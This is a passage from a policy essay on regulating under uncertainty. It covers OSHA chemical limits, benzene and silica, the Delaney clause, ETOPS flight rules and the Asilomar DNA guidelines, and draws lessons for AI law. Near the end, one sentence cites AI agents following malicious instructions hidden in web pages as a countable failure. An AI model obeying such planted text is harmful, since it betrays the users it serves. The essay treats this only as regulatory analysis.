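| EU precautionary principle | Has anyone assessed the risk scientifically, and is the measure proportionate? |

*Massachusetts v. EPA* could matter most in practice. Officials often oppose AI rules by arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China. If a statute required an agency to restrict models that it reasonably expects to help people build biological weapons, the China argument would resemble the EPA's argument about foreign negotiations, and a court could reject it for the same reason. The agency could still argue that existing tests cannot show whether a model gives such help, but it would have to support that claim.

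*Heckler* applies less clearly to AI because so few companies build the most capable models. A developer would have a fair argument for a hearing on its own model, and a regulator that wanted its rule to survive a court challenge would be wise to offer one.

Article 5.7 covers only food safety and animal and plant health, so it does not apply to AI models. But its conditions would be easy to copy into an AI law. They would fill a gap in the American cases, which require an agency to explain its uncertainty but seldom require it to try to reduce that uncertainty.

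More importantly, the American tests apply only once a legislature has given an agency a task. Nobody can sue Congress for failing to pass an AI safety law. Some powers that officials already use are also exempt from most of this scrutiny. For example, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review. If the Commerce Department relied on that act when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it did not have to show a court that it had weighed the evidence.

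## Workplace chemicals: limits frozen since 1971 and a delayed benzene rule

OSHA, which sets safety rules for most American workplaces, has run into both dangers described so far. It still enforces hundreds of chemical exposure limits that it has considered outdated for decades. It has also taken years, more than forty in one case, to tighten limits on substances that were killing people.

### The shortcut of 1971

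When Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, it wanted the new agency, OSHA, to have rules quickly. For two years, OSHA could adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus standards" without public comment or hearings, and it had to adopt them unless it decided that they would not make workers safer.

In May 1971 OSHA used this power to issue about 425 permissible exposure limits, which cap the concentration of a substance in workplace air, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. About 400 were already in federal rules for government contractors and originated in a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of workplace health specialists. Most of the others, including a limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) for benzene, came from a private standards body.

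Congress meant these limits as a start and expected OSHA to keep improving them. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), they mostly reflect a chemical's immediate effects, not newer research on diseases that develop slowly at lower doses. But the shortcut expired after two years. The 1970 act and later court rulings require OSHA to do far more to change a limit than it did to adopt one.

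| | Adopting a limit in 1971 | Changing it later |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Not needed | Required |
| Public hearing | Not needed | Required if someone asks for one |
| Danger | No finding needed | OSHA must show that workers face a significant risk under the current limit |
| Technology | No finding needed | OSHA must show that the affected industries can meet the new limit |
| Cost | No finding needed | OSHA must show that the new limit is unlikely to threaten an industry's existence |

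### One rule for 428 chemicals

By 1988 OSHA had completed only 24 rules on individual substances under the full procedure. It said that at this rate, reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades and it would never keep up with new ones. So in 1989 it issued a single rule covering 428 substances. The rule lowered 212 limits and added limits for 164 substances that had none. OSHA chose the substances by comparing its limits with ACGIH's latest list, and about 90% of the final limits were identical to ACGIH's. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 683 deaths a year.

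Many companies and unions supported the update, but others sued. Industry groups complained that OSHA had put too many substances into one rule and allowed too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, thought the method produced limits that were too weak. The challengers disputed only 23 of the limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428.

The court in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (Justia) allowed OSHA to combine many substances in one rule if the evidence supported each limit separately. But OSHA had rarely estimated how dangerous a chemical was at existing exposures, and it had assessed costs for broad sectors instead of single industries.

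Some of the court's examples are embarrassing for OSHA. The agency had cited no studies for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. It had compared dry cleaners' costs of controlling a solvent with the sales and profits of the whole personal services sector, which includes barbers and funeral homes. OSHA itself estimated that its limit for the carcinogen vinyl bromide would still allow 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, and said it had lacked the time to analyse the chemical properly.

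Yet the judges accepted that a combined rule might have been the only practical way to carry out "a much needed revision". They could easily believe that OSHA had no time for 428 detailed studies. But they said OSHA would have to ask Congress to change the law if it wanted to use a combined rule.

The court judged the new limits against the analysis that the law required, but the alternative for workers was the 1971 limits, which had even less analysis behind them. The government decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, and in March 1993 OSHA dropped the stricter limits and returned to the old ones. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice that made the change official, said many of the restored limits were out of date and did not protect workers well enough. Some states that run their own workplace safety programmes kept the 1989 limits.

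OSHA tried again in 1995 on a much smaller scale. It picked 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20 and studied seven, then dropped the project after several years without issuing a rule. Companies had already reduced exposure to some of the seven, and OSHA said that fully analysing others would have taken too many resources. Oregon lowered its own average limit for manganese, one of the seven, to 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre in 2021 (Oregon OSHA, *Adoption of Rules to Reduce Manganese Permissible Exposure Limit*, 2021).

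### The list that stayed voluntary

ACGIH has continued to revise its voluntary list every year to keep up with the science, but the 1968 limits that became law have hardly changed.

ACGIH can change its limits easily partly because nobody has to obey them. It considers only health, so it does not have to find out whether a foundry or a dry cleaner could meet a new value, and it says its values are not meant to serve as legal standards. The ease of changing them is therefore not enough to show that OSHA should have left its own limits voluntary. An employer who ignores ACGIH's values breaks no federal exposure limit. Many large companies follow stricter limits than OSHA's, but workers elsewhere cannot count on that.

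OSHA now lists the limits it enforces on its website beside ACGIH's values, California's limits and those recommended by a federal research institute. It suggests that employers consider using these alternatives because it believes that some exposures its own rules allow may be hazardous.

A binding list of limits can be kept up to date. In 2026, European Union lawmakers were working on the sixth revision of a directive that limits workers' exposure to carcinogens. That April, the European Parliament's employment committee backed new limits for cobalt and several other substances by 45 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, according to Reader.gr's *Κομισιόν* (2026). European legislators revise the list themselves, whereas Congress left the job to OSHA and the courts then made it very laborious. In C&EN's *Another Run At Worker Protection*, David Michaels, then head of OSHA, said that a new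 limit could require hundreds or even thousands of pages of analysis for each chemical and industry.

The American limits were still in force in July 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Air contaminants*. OSHA says it has used the full procedure to set new limits for 16 substances since 1970 and to issue standards without limits for 13 carcinogens.

OSHA's recent proposals on chemicals would loosen protection. In July 2025 it proposed relaxing the respirator requirements in its standards for asbestos, lead and other substances, and AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health professionals, lists benzene among those substances. OSHA argues that these requirements duplicate its general rules on respirators. Hearings began in August 2026, and 28 Democrats in Congress asked OSHA in late October to drop the changes, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Seeks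 to Weaken Respirator Protections for Workers Exposed to Asbestos*. More than a year after proposing the changes, OSHA had not made them final. The slow procedure that blocks better limits therefore also makes it somewhat harder to weaken existing protections.

### Benzene and the "significant risk" test

Benzene is a case in which a regulator tried to tighten a single limit on incomplete evidence. In the 1970s, researchers studied people who had worked with benzene at two Goodyear plants in Ohio that made a rubber-based food wrap. Public Health Watch's *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier industry remains in denial* (2023) reports that these workers were five to ten times as likely to develop leukaemia as the general public, at exposures that experts had once considered safe.

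OSHA responded with an emergency limit of 1 ppm, a tenth of the 1971 figure, and made the cut permanent in 1978. It had found no evidence of a safe level of exposure. Its policy for carcinogens was to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet, which it judged to be 1 ppm for benzene. It did not estimate how many workers would die if the limit stayed at 10 ppm.

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, challenged the rule. An appeals court suspended it and then struck it down, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld that result. Under the leading opinion, OSHA could lower a limit only after showing that workers faced a "significant" risk under the existing one. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not count as significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing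 petrol vapour containing 2% benzene might well.

Under the opinion, OSHA did not need certainty or an exact probability of harm, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Since then, OSHA has generally treated one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as a clearly significant risk.

This is a reasonable question to ask of a safety rule, but the Court asked it only of the new limit. OSHA had adopted the 10 ppm limit in 1971 without showing that it was safe, and that limit now became the default until the agency proved it dangerous. The Court also announced the test two years after OSHA issued the rule, so the agency could not have known exactly what it would have to prove.

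OSHA returned to 1 ppm in 1987, after nine years of further research and argument. By then it had new animal experiments and better studies of workers. One of these, *Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment*, calculated that each reduction in the permitted exposure would bring a disproportionate gain in protection. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), OSHA predicted that even 1 ppm would lead to 10 deaths per 1,000 workers. That is ten times the risk in the Court's example, but OSHA did not think industry could go lower.

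### Estimating the deaths

Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated that benzene exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would cause 30 to 490 extra deaths from leukaemia.

Nicholson and Landrigan began with 238,000 workers exposed to benzene in seven kinds of occupation. They estimated that 9,600 breathed between 1 and 10 ppm and 370 breathed more than 10 ppm. Three earlier studies of exposed workers suggested that a 45-year working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause 44 to 152 extra leukaemia deaths, apparently per 1,000 workers. They assumed that lower or shorter exposures would cause proportionately fewer deaths.

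Someone who breathed 5 ppm for nine years would accumulate 45 ppm-years (5 × 9), a tenth of the 450 that a worker would accumulate at 10 ppm over 45 years. The extra risk would then be a tenth as large, or about 4 to 15 extra deaths per 1,000 workers. If all 9,600 people in the main group had this exposure, there would be between 42 and 146 extra deaths.

The upper end of the published range is about 16 times its lower end, whereas the risk figures from the three studies differ by a factor of only 3.5. The rest of the spread presumably comes from uncertainty about how much benzene people breathed and for how long. *Review and update of leukemia risk potentially associated with occupational exposure* (Brett, Rodricks and Chinchilli, 1989) found that the many risk estimates that followed the Supreme Court's decision differed mainly in how researchers had estimated exposure and in the formula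 that linked exposure to disease.

Much of the uncertainty goes back to the 1940s, when few people measured the air in factories. *Consistencies and inconsistencies underlying the quantitative assessment of leukemia risk from benzene* (1989) compared workers' blood tests from that decade with the exposures that researchers had assumed. The results were more consistent with much higher exposures. If the workers had breathed more benzene than researchers thought, each unit was less dangerous, and the estimates of risk were too high. The same paper suggested that benzene might cause leukaemia only above some threshold, in which case assuming that risk is proportional to exposure would exaggerate the deaths among people with low exposures.

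The later study *Temporal Variation in the Association between Benzene and Leukemia Mortality* found that the added risk fades with time after exposure, which a simple total of ppm-years cannot capture. The estimate also attributes all exposure above 1 ppm to the delay, although some employers would probably have broken the 1978 rule or needed time to comply. On the other hand, it leaves out deaths from lymphoma and aplastic anaemia (bone marrow failure).

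So the true number may lie outside the range, but it is unlikely to be zero. Nicholson and Landrigan concluded that courts should accept strong evidence of danger even when it is incomplete. Their figures support the claim that the delay killed people, but they cover only deaths, so they do not show whether the rule was worth its cost.

### Forty-two years for silica

Silica dust, which workers breathe when they cut stone or concrete, scars the lungs and causes cancer. OSHA took its first silica limit from an older consensus standard. In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, advised that this limit was too weak. OSHA began work on a new rule that year and finished it in 2016.

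Silverstein (2012), a former policy director at OSHA, explained much of the delay to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Michael Silverstein, MD, MPH*. OSHA did not have a draft ready for a required small-business review until 2003. It sent a later version to the White House budget office in February 2011, and that office still had it when he testified fourteen months later.

OSHA had estimated that the stricter silica limit would prevent 60 deaths a year. Silverstein multiplied this by 41 years of expected delay and got nearly 2,500 deaths. That total overstates how many deaths could have been avoided, since no agency could have finished the rule on the day it started. Several OSHA rules of the 1970s took between one and four years. If the silica rule had taken four, OSHA would have finished it in 1978, and the same estimate of 60 a year gives 2,280 deaths over the following 38 years. The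 yearly figure was preliminary and probably did not stay constant, so this total is only a rough estimate.

Silica was an extreme case, but long delays were common. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that the standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed additional procedures, changing priorities and demanding judges. Silverstein noted that more than a quarter of the 58 standards had taken over ten years. He also pointed out that GAO had counted only finished standards, so the average left out silica and made OSHA look faster than it was.

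These figures are better evidence of ossification than the Interior Department's rules, which were mostly routine. Scientific doubt does not explain all of the delay. In 2004, negotiators for the groups that a construction crane rule would affect agreed on it unanimously, but OSHA did not issue it until 2010.

Silverstein argued that the quick rules of the 1970s were no worse than the slow ones that followed. The 1978 cotton dust rule supports this. By 2000, the share of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease caused by the dust, had fallen from 12% to below 1%. But OSHA also adopted its first permanent benzene rule quickly, and the courts struck it down.

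### Early binding or costly revision?

OSHA was probably right to adopt the 1971 limits early, but they have lasted too long. The agency completed 24 rules on single substances in roughly its first 17 years. At that pace, it would have needed about 300 years to set 425 limits one by one, and most of the chemicals would have had no federal limit in the meantime.

Congress made a mistake when it let OSHA copy a private list in 1971 but gave it no comparable way to adopt later editions. Some of the experts GAO consulted wanted OSHA to be able to update old health standards in groups, using industry consensus standards as support. That would be faster, but someone would still have to check whether employers could meet the new limits, because ACGIH doesn't consider this when it sets its values. Legislators who turn a voluntary AI testing standard into law will also have to decide whether to give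 regulators a quick way to adopt later versions.

OSHA's timing mattered more with benzene. The 1978 rule might have survived if OSHA had first estimated the number of deaths at 10 ppm. But if it had waited for the studies that supported the 1987 rule, workers would have faced much the same danger as they did after it lost in court. The Supreme Court caused only part of the delay, because OSHA knew from 1980 what it had to prove and still took seven more years to restore the limit.

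The delay in replacing the first silica limit had little to do with when that limit became binding. By 1974, federal researchers had told OSHA that the limit was inadequate, and OSHA agreed. No court had struck down a new rule, but OSHA had to get one through its own analysis and several rounds of review while its staff were also needed for other work.

The 1970 act also sets no deadline for OSHA to review old limits. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, requires the EPA to regularly review its standards for certain air pollutants, and EPA officials told GAO that this requirement had helped them set standards.

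## Food additives, twin-engine aircraft and recombinant DNA

OSHA adopted its limits easily in 1971 and then struggled to change them. Three other American regimes began with equally uncertain facts but differed in who could revise the first rules and how. Congress wrote its rule on food additives into a statute and gave the regulator no power to revise it. The aviation regulator tied a safety limit to something airlines could measure. The main funder of genetic research issued guidelines less than two years after scientists called for a pause, but included no procedure for changing them.

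### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress added the Delaney clause to the law on food additives. It forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. A 1960 law did the same for colourings. The FDA cannot weigh the cancer risk against an additive's benefits.

A substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals may not cause it in people. Researchers feed the animals far more than people eat, because testing small doses would require impossibly large experiments, as with Weinberg's mice. A positive result therefore does not establish that much smaller doses are harmful or that people react as rats do. The Delaney clause in effect requires the FDA to assume that both are true. Regulators often make cautious assumptions until they have better evidence, but the clause requires the FDA to disregard that evidence when it arrives.

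This does have an advantage. The FDA needs only a sound animal study, not the proof of significant risk that OSHA must produce.

### Saccharin

In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin, then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, after rats that ate large amounts of it developed bladder tumours. The proposal started a public argument about whether the Delaney clause made sense.

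Congress kept the clause but made an exception for saccharin. Its *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* of November 1977 barred the government for 18 months from restricting saccharin based on existing studies, though a new study could still have justified a ban. The act also called for research, preferably by the National Academy of Sciences, into how well scientists could predict human cancer from animal results. In the meantime, products had to carry a warning that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals, and the health secretary could revise or remove the warning as knowledge changed.

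Congress then extended the moratorium repeatedly, and the FDA did not withdraw its proposal until 1991. By then researchers were working out why the rats got cancer. According to the National Toxicology Program's *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens*, the tumours appeared mainly in male rats whose diet was at least 3% sodium saccharin. At those doses, crystals form in a rat's urine and damage the lining of the bladder. The lining grows new cells to repair itself, and tumours can develop as the cells multiply. Human urine has a different composition, so scientists would not expect the same effect in people.

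The doses were also far above what a person would get from diet drinks. According to the EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste* (2010), a diet of 1% sodium saccharin, or about 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, had no effect on rats. Scaled crudely by body weight, that is 35 grams a day for a 70-kilogram person, which would be as sweet as 10.5 kilograms of sugar.

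The official lists changed slowly. The National Toxicology Program, which compiles the US government's list of carcinogens, added saccharin in 1981 and removed it in 2000. Congress then repealed the warning label, 23 years after the FDA proposed the ban. The EPA had classified discarded saccharin as hazardous waste solely because of the cancer evidence, and it kept that classification until the end of 2010.

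Not everyone agreed with these decisions. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* records that the programme's scientific advisers had voted 4–3 against removal in 1997. The National Toxicology Program could not exclude a small added risk for some groups, such as heavy users of artificial sweeteners. It thought that any cancer-causing effect in people was weak, and that the available human studies could neither prove nor disprove one. Research had explained the rat tumours well enough to remove the main reason for suspicion, but had not proved saccharin harmless.

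Kenneth Olden, who directed the institute that issued the 2000 list, called the original listing a "prudent, protective step" in the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. That seems fair, because officials could withdraw a listing. A ban under the Delaney clause would have been much harder to undo. It would probably also have reduced the incentive to do the research, since saccharin could not have gone back on sale without an act of Congress, even after the discovery about rat urine. The Calorie Control Council, an industry group, used that research in 1996 to ask for the delisting.

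### Red No. 3

Congress did not make an exception for Red No. 3, a dye that gives sweets and icing a cherry colour. The FDA had permanently approved it for food in 1969. According to Devine News' *FDA revoked authorization for Red Dye No. 3 this year*, the agency refused to approve it for cosmetics in 1990 because it caused cancer in rats, and announced in 1992 that it would withdraw the food approval too. It took more than thirty years to do so. Consumer groups petitioned the FDA in 2022, and California banned the dye from food.

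In January 2025 the FDA finally revoked the approval "as a matter of law". The FDA (2025) explained in the same announcement that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that the available science did not support claims that it puts people at risk. Food manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to remove the dye, and makers of drugs that people swallow have another year.

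Saccharin is therefore still on sale and Red No. 3 is being phased out, although officials concluded in both cases that the rat tumours arose in a way that does not apply to people. The outcomes differed for political reasons. Many people wanted saccharin and had no substitute, so Congress stepped in, but few would miss one red dye among several. Losing the dye may do the public little harm, but the decision did not depend on whether it is dangerous to people. The long wait after 1992 also suggests that an agency may have considerable freedom over when to act, even when the law dictates what it must decide.

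### Sixty minutes from an airport

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to require twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. This prevented airlines from flying them straight across most oceans. If one engine failed, it was uncertain how likely the other was to fail before the aircraft could land. The FAA had based the limit on older, less reliable engines, but the regulation applied "unless otherwise authorized", so the FAA could approve routes beyond the limit without rewriting the rule.

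According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), in 1977 the agency allowed some flights in the Caribbean to go up to 75 minutes from an airport. In June 1985 it published guidance on getting approval for 120 minutes, mainly so that airlines could fly twin-engine aircraft to Europe. It raised the maximum to 180 minutes in December 1988.

To qualify, an aircraft had to meet a limit on how often its engines shut down in flight. The current limits are in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*:

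| Maximum time from an airport | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown every |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 or fewer | 20,000 engine-hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 or fewer | 50,000 engine-hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 or fewer | 100,000 engine-hours |

The FAA calculates the shutdown rate over the previous 12 months for every aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. These aircraft must normally first accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours in service, which is enough to tell a good engine from a mediocre one. An engine with a shutdown rate of 0.05 would shut down about 12 or 13 times in 250,000 hours, and the limit for 180 minutes allows five. If shutdowns occur independently, such an engine would meet that limit by luck only about 1.5% of the time.

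A simplified calculation shows why a lower shutdown rate can justify a longer diversion. Suppose each engine has a probability *r* of shutting down in any hour. On a flight of *h* hours, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 2*hr*. If the aircraft then needs *t* hours to reach an airport, the chance that the other engine stops on the way is about *tr*. The chance of losing both is therefore roughly

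2*hr* × *tr* = 2*htr*².

The danger is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the shutdown rate. If the rate falls from 0.05 to 0.02 per 1,000 hours while the diversion time rises from two hours to three, the danger falls by about three-quarters, to about one in 50 million for an eight-hour flight.

The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. They might not if, for example, a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. The FAA therefore has special requirements for maintenance work on both engines, and also inspects the aircraft's other systems and each airline's procedures. An airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft at 120 minutes before it could fly at 180.

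### How the trigger worked

Suppose a new twin-engine aircraft had a shutdown rate of 0.04. Under the 1988 guidance, the FAA could approve it for 120 minutes if the manufacturer listed the causes of the shutdowns and showed that fixing them would lower the rate to 0.02. After a year of flights at 120 minutes, the aircraft could qualify for 180.

The FAA kept monitoring the rate after approval. If the rate rose above the target, the agency asked the manufacturers what they were doing about it, and could order repairs or withdraw the approval. Withdrawal was not automatic, so the FAA could consider whether a bad year reflected a real fault.

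Worldwide, airlines made fewer than 1,000 of these extended flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. By then, engines were shutting down less than half as often as in the 1980s. Engines might have improved without the FAA's limits, but the limits gave manufacturers and airlines a commercial reason to record each failure and fix its cause, since longer routes depended on doing so.

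Aircraft makers did not want to wait years for a new model to build up flying hours. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced another route, "early ETOPS", that required no service record. The manufacturer had to show that it had eliminated the design faults that had caused engine shutdowns in its earlier aircraft, carry out demanding ground and flight tests, and keep reporting problems after the aircraft entered service. The FAA could accept this partly because it had learned from decades of failures what to look for.

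The FAA had made all these changes through guidance and special approvals. Putting them into a regulation took much longer. The agency asked an advisory committee to start work in June 2000, proposed a rule in November 2003 and issued it in January 2007. The new rule also covered passenger aircraft with three or four engines on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport. Their operators objected that they had flown such routes safely for 35 years without the rule.

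The FAA replied that engine failure is only one reason to divert. Any aircraft may have a fire or lose cabin pressure, and by Boeing's count 33 of 73 pressure losses at cruising altitude between 1980 and 2000 happened on aircraft with more than two engines. The number of engines had been a reasonable guide to the risk of engine failure, but the old rules had neglected other dangers. Even so, the FAA compromised with the operators by dropping its planned maintenance requirements for aircraft with more than two engines and exempting those built within the next eight years from the new design approval.

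### A pause, a meeting and guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague telephoned Berg to object that the virus might cause cancer in people (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). Berg later abandoned the experiment.

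In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can copy. In a passage that *Trust in Science* quotes, the scientists warned of new infectious material whose properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance".

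About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment. Researchers could use physical containment, such as a more secure laboratory, and biological containment, such as bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the guidelines at first bound only NIH-funded researchers. Other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to comply too. Private companies didn't have to comply, but most chose to.

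### The guidelines freeze, then loosen

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, could start an epidemic. Specialists in a neighbouring field could therefore have reduced some of the uncertainty of 1975 with what they already knew.

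The guidelines included a promise of frequent revision but no procedure for it. Fredrickson had avoided the formal procedures of regulatory agencies because he feared they would make it harder to keep up with new information. But opponents of the research attacked the lack of a proper process, and the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

An NIH committee began revising the guidelines in January 1977. It held a workshop on the bacteria in June and had a new draft by September. The government then held a public hearing, consulted more experts, published another proposal in July 1978 and held another hearing before the revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. Meanwhile it had to defend two lawsuits. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. The other suit was meant to block an NIH study of how dangerous the research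 was, and could have prevented the government from collecting the evidence that the dispute was about. That suit failed in March 1978.

The 1979 guidelines exempted many experiments that scientists by then considered harmless. They also included a procedure for making further changes. The NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, and then the director decided. Johnson lists further relaxations in January and November 1980, July 1981 and April 1982. The 1981 change, made five years after the first guidelines, exempted research with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used.

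In 1981, two prominent scientists proposed making the NIH's rules voluntary, but the committee voted 17–3 the next year for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judge in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the early fears were greatly overstated. The guidelines therefore delayed useful research, in some cases for years. But nobody could have been confident in 1974 that the fears were overstated, and the pause was short. Fredrickson, who regretted much of what followed, still thought that scientists facing such uncertainty should again begin with caution.

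Congress might have made the restrictions last longer. In 1977 and 1978, members introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, some of which proposed licences or a complete moratorium. None passed. If one had, the NIH might have needed new legislation to relax the rules, as the FDA does for additives that cause cancer in rats.

*Asilomar Goes Underground* shows that the number of local laws on recombinant DNA in the Boston area grew even as concern about the hazards faded. University scientists disliked the laws, but biotechnology companies and their investors welcomed predictable rules. This fits Nielson's argument that stable rules can encourage investment.

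### What Asilomar left out

Cobb's main criticism is that the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The biologist David Baltimore told participants that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that they were not there to discuss that use. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses. The organisers left this out, and the statement said only that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment then available. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA.

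Secure laboratories and weakened bacteria protect people against accidents but do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm. The omission was therefore serious, though a stronger statement would probably not have changed Soviet policy. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons and continued its programme after the treaty took effect in March 1975.

The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, says the organisers also excluded future industrial and medical uses. Earlier in the decade, people had argued about whether scientists should alter human beings at all. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, public debate after Asilomar turned to accidents and who should regulate the research. A non-scientist who attended the meeting writes for the Genetic Literacy Project that participants who returned for a reunion 25 years later agreed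 it had succeeded only because the organisers limited it to safety.

The critics and this participant agree about what happened but differ over whether it was a good compromise. Research could help show whether a bacterium might escape and infect people, but not whether anyone should redesign human genes, which depends mainly on values. Separating the two questions was reasonable, but the people at Asilomar had no special authority over the second and left no other body to take it up.

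The 1975 meeting may also be hard to repeat. Michigan Public (2025) notes that few people could do the work then, whereas many now have access to biotechnology. In AI, the problem is instead that a few secretive companies drive development, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. A few companies could in principle agree more easily than thousands of laboratories, but they compete for customers and investment, and outsiders would struggle to check that they were keeping to the agreement.

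### Why the outcomes differed

| | Food additives | Twin-engine aircraft | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in doubt | Do substances that cause cancer in animals also cause it in people? | How likely are both engines to fail? | Could altered organisms escape and cause disease? |
| First answer | Assume that they do | Stay within 60 minutes of an airport | Pause, then contain the experiments |
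| Who could change it | Congress | The FAA | The NIH director |
| Evidence that came | How the rat tumours arise | Shutdown records from the world's fleet | Expert advice on infection and studies of the bacteria |
| Time to revise | 23 years for saccharin's label; the clause itself still stands | 11 years from the first exemption to 180 minutes | Two and a half years to the first revision, five to exempt most studies |

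The FAA had the easiest fact to measure. Engine shutdowns were common enough to count and seldom hurt anyone, because the aircraft could land on the other engine. The FAA could use them to estimate the risk of a crash without waiting for crashes. Nobody could do the same for an epidemic from a laboratory, which had never happened, or for a cancer risk too small for human studies to detect. Researchers made progress on both questions by answering narrower ones, such as whether K-12 could spread and why rats develop tumours.

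Changes to the rules also depended on each agency's powers and procedures, not only on measurement. The evidence on Red No. 3 was much like the evidence on saccharin, but it made no difference because the FDA had no power to act on it. The NIH had useful evidence by 1977 but did not change its guidelines until 1979. It then changed them four times in little more than three years once it had a procedure for doing so.

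It also mattered that airlines and scientists stood to gain from better evidence. Both started under strict limits, which regulators loosened when the evidence was favorable. Airlines wanted longer routes and scientists wanted fewer restrictions, so both had reason to help the regulator learn. AI companies, by contrast, can usually release a model without passing any test, so new evidence is more likely to bring restrictions, and they have less reason to produce it. Of the changes described here, the closest to this situation is the FAA's rule for larger aircraft, which took more than six years and ended in exemptions.

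The aviation approach suits AI failures that are frequent and individually minor, such as an AI agent following malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Developers could count these failures per million tasks, and a regulator could allow riskier uses as the rate fell. However, an engine type stays in service for decades, while developers replace their models within months and attackers keep changing their methods. Regulators could partly address this by adapting the Boeing 777 procedure and requiring developers to show that a new model lacks the known faults of earlier ones. Even then, they would have no formula like the one for two engines to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the rate of small failures.

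A law that banned every model that gave dangerous help in a laboratory test would resemble the Delaney clause. The test might exaggerate the danger, for instance if the testers had skills most attackers lack, or miss abilities that someone later finds a way to draw out. Legislators could adopt a cautious assumption and still let developers present evidence against it, which the FDA cannot do for a food dye.

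Recombinant DNA looks most like advanced AI in the kind of fear it caused. Scientists worried that something new, with properties they could not fully predict, might spread beyond their control. But the NIH funded most of the research it wanted to restrict and could withhold the money, whereas private investors fund the leading AI developers. Biologists could also use a weakened strain of bacteria and still get the results they wanted. AI developers cannot switch to a weaker model so easily, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones their customers pay for.

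## Binding rules that can change with the evidence

The FAA could let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from airports because its regulation allowed exceptions, but the NIH guidelines did not change until the agency added a procedure for revising them. Lawmakers can plan for revision from the start by making a rule provisional, and they can write the revision clause in several ways.

| Device | Typical wording | Who has to act |
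|---|---|---|
| Review clause | "The agency shall review this limit every five years" | The agency |
| Sunset clause | "This act expires on 31 December 2030" | The legislature, if it wants to keep the rule |
| Trigger | "If failures exceed 1 in 10,000, the developer shall suspend sales" | Whoever measures the failures |
| Default assumption | "The agency shall assume that the product is dangerous unless its maker shows otherwise" | Whoever wants an exception |
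| Delegated updating | "The agency may amend the figure in section 3" | The agency |
| Principle first | "Developers shall keep risk at an acceptable level" | The developer, then the regulator |

### Review clauses

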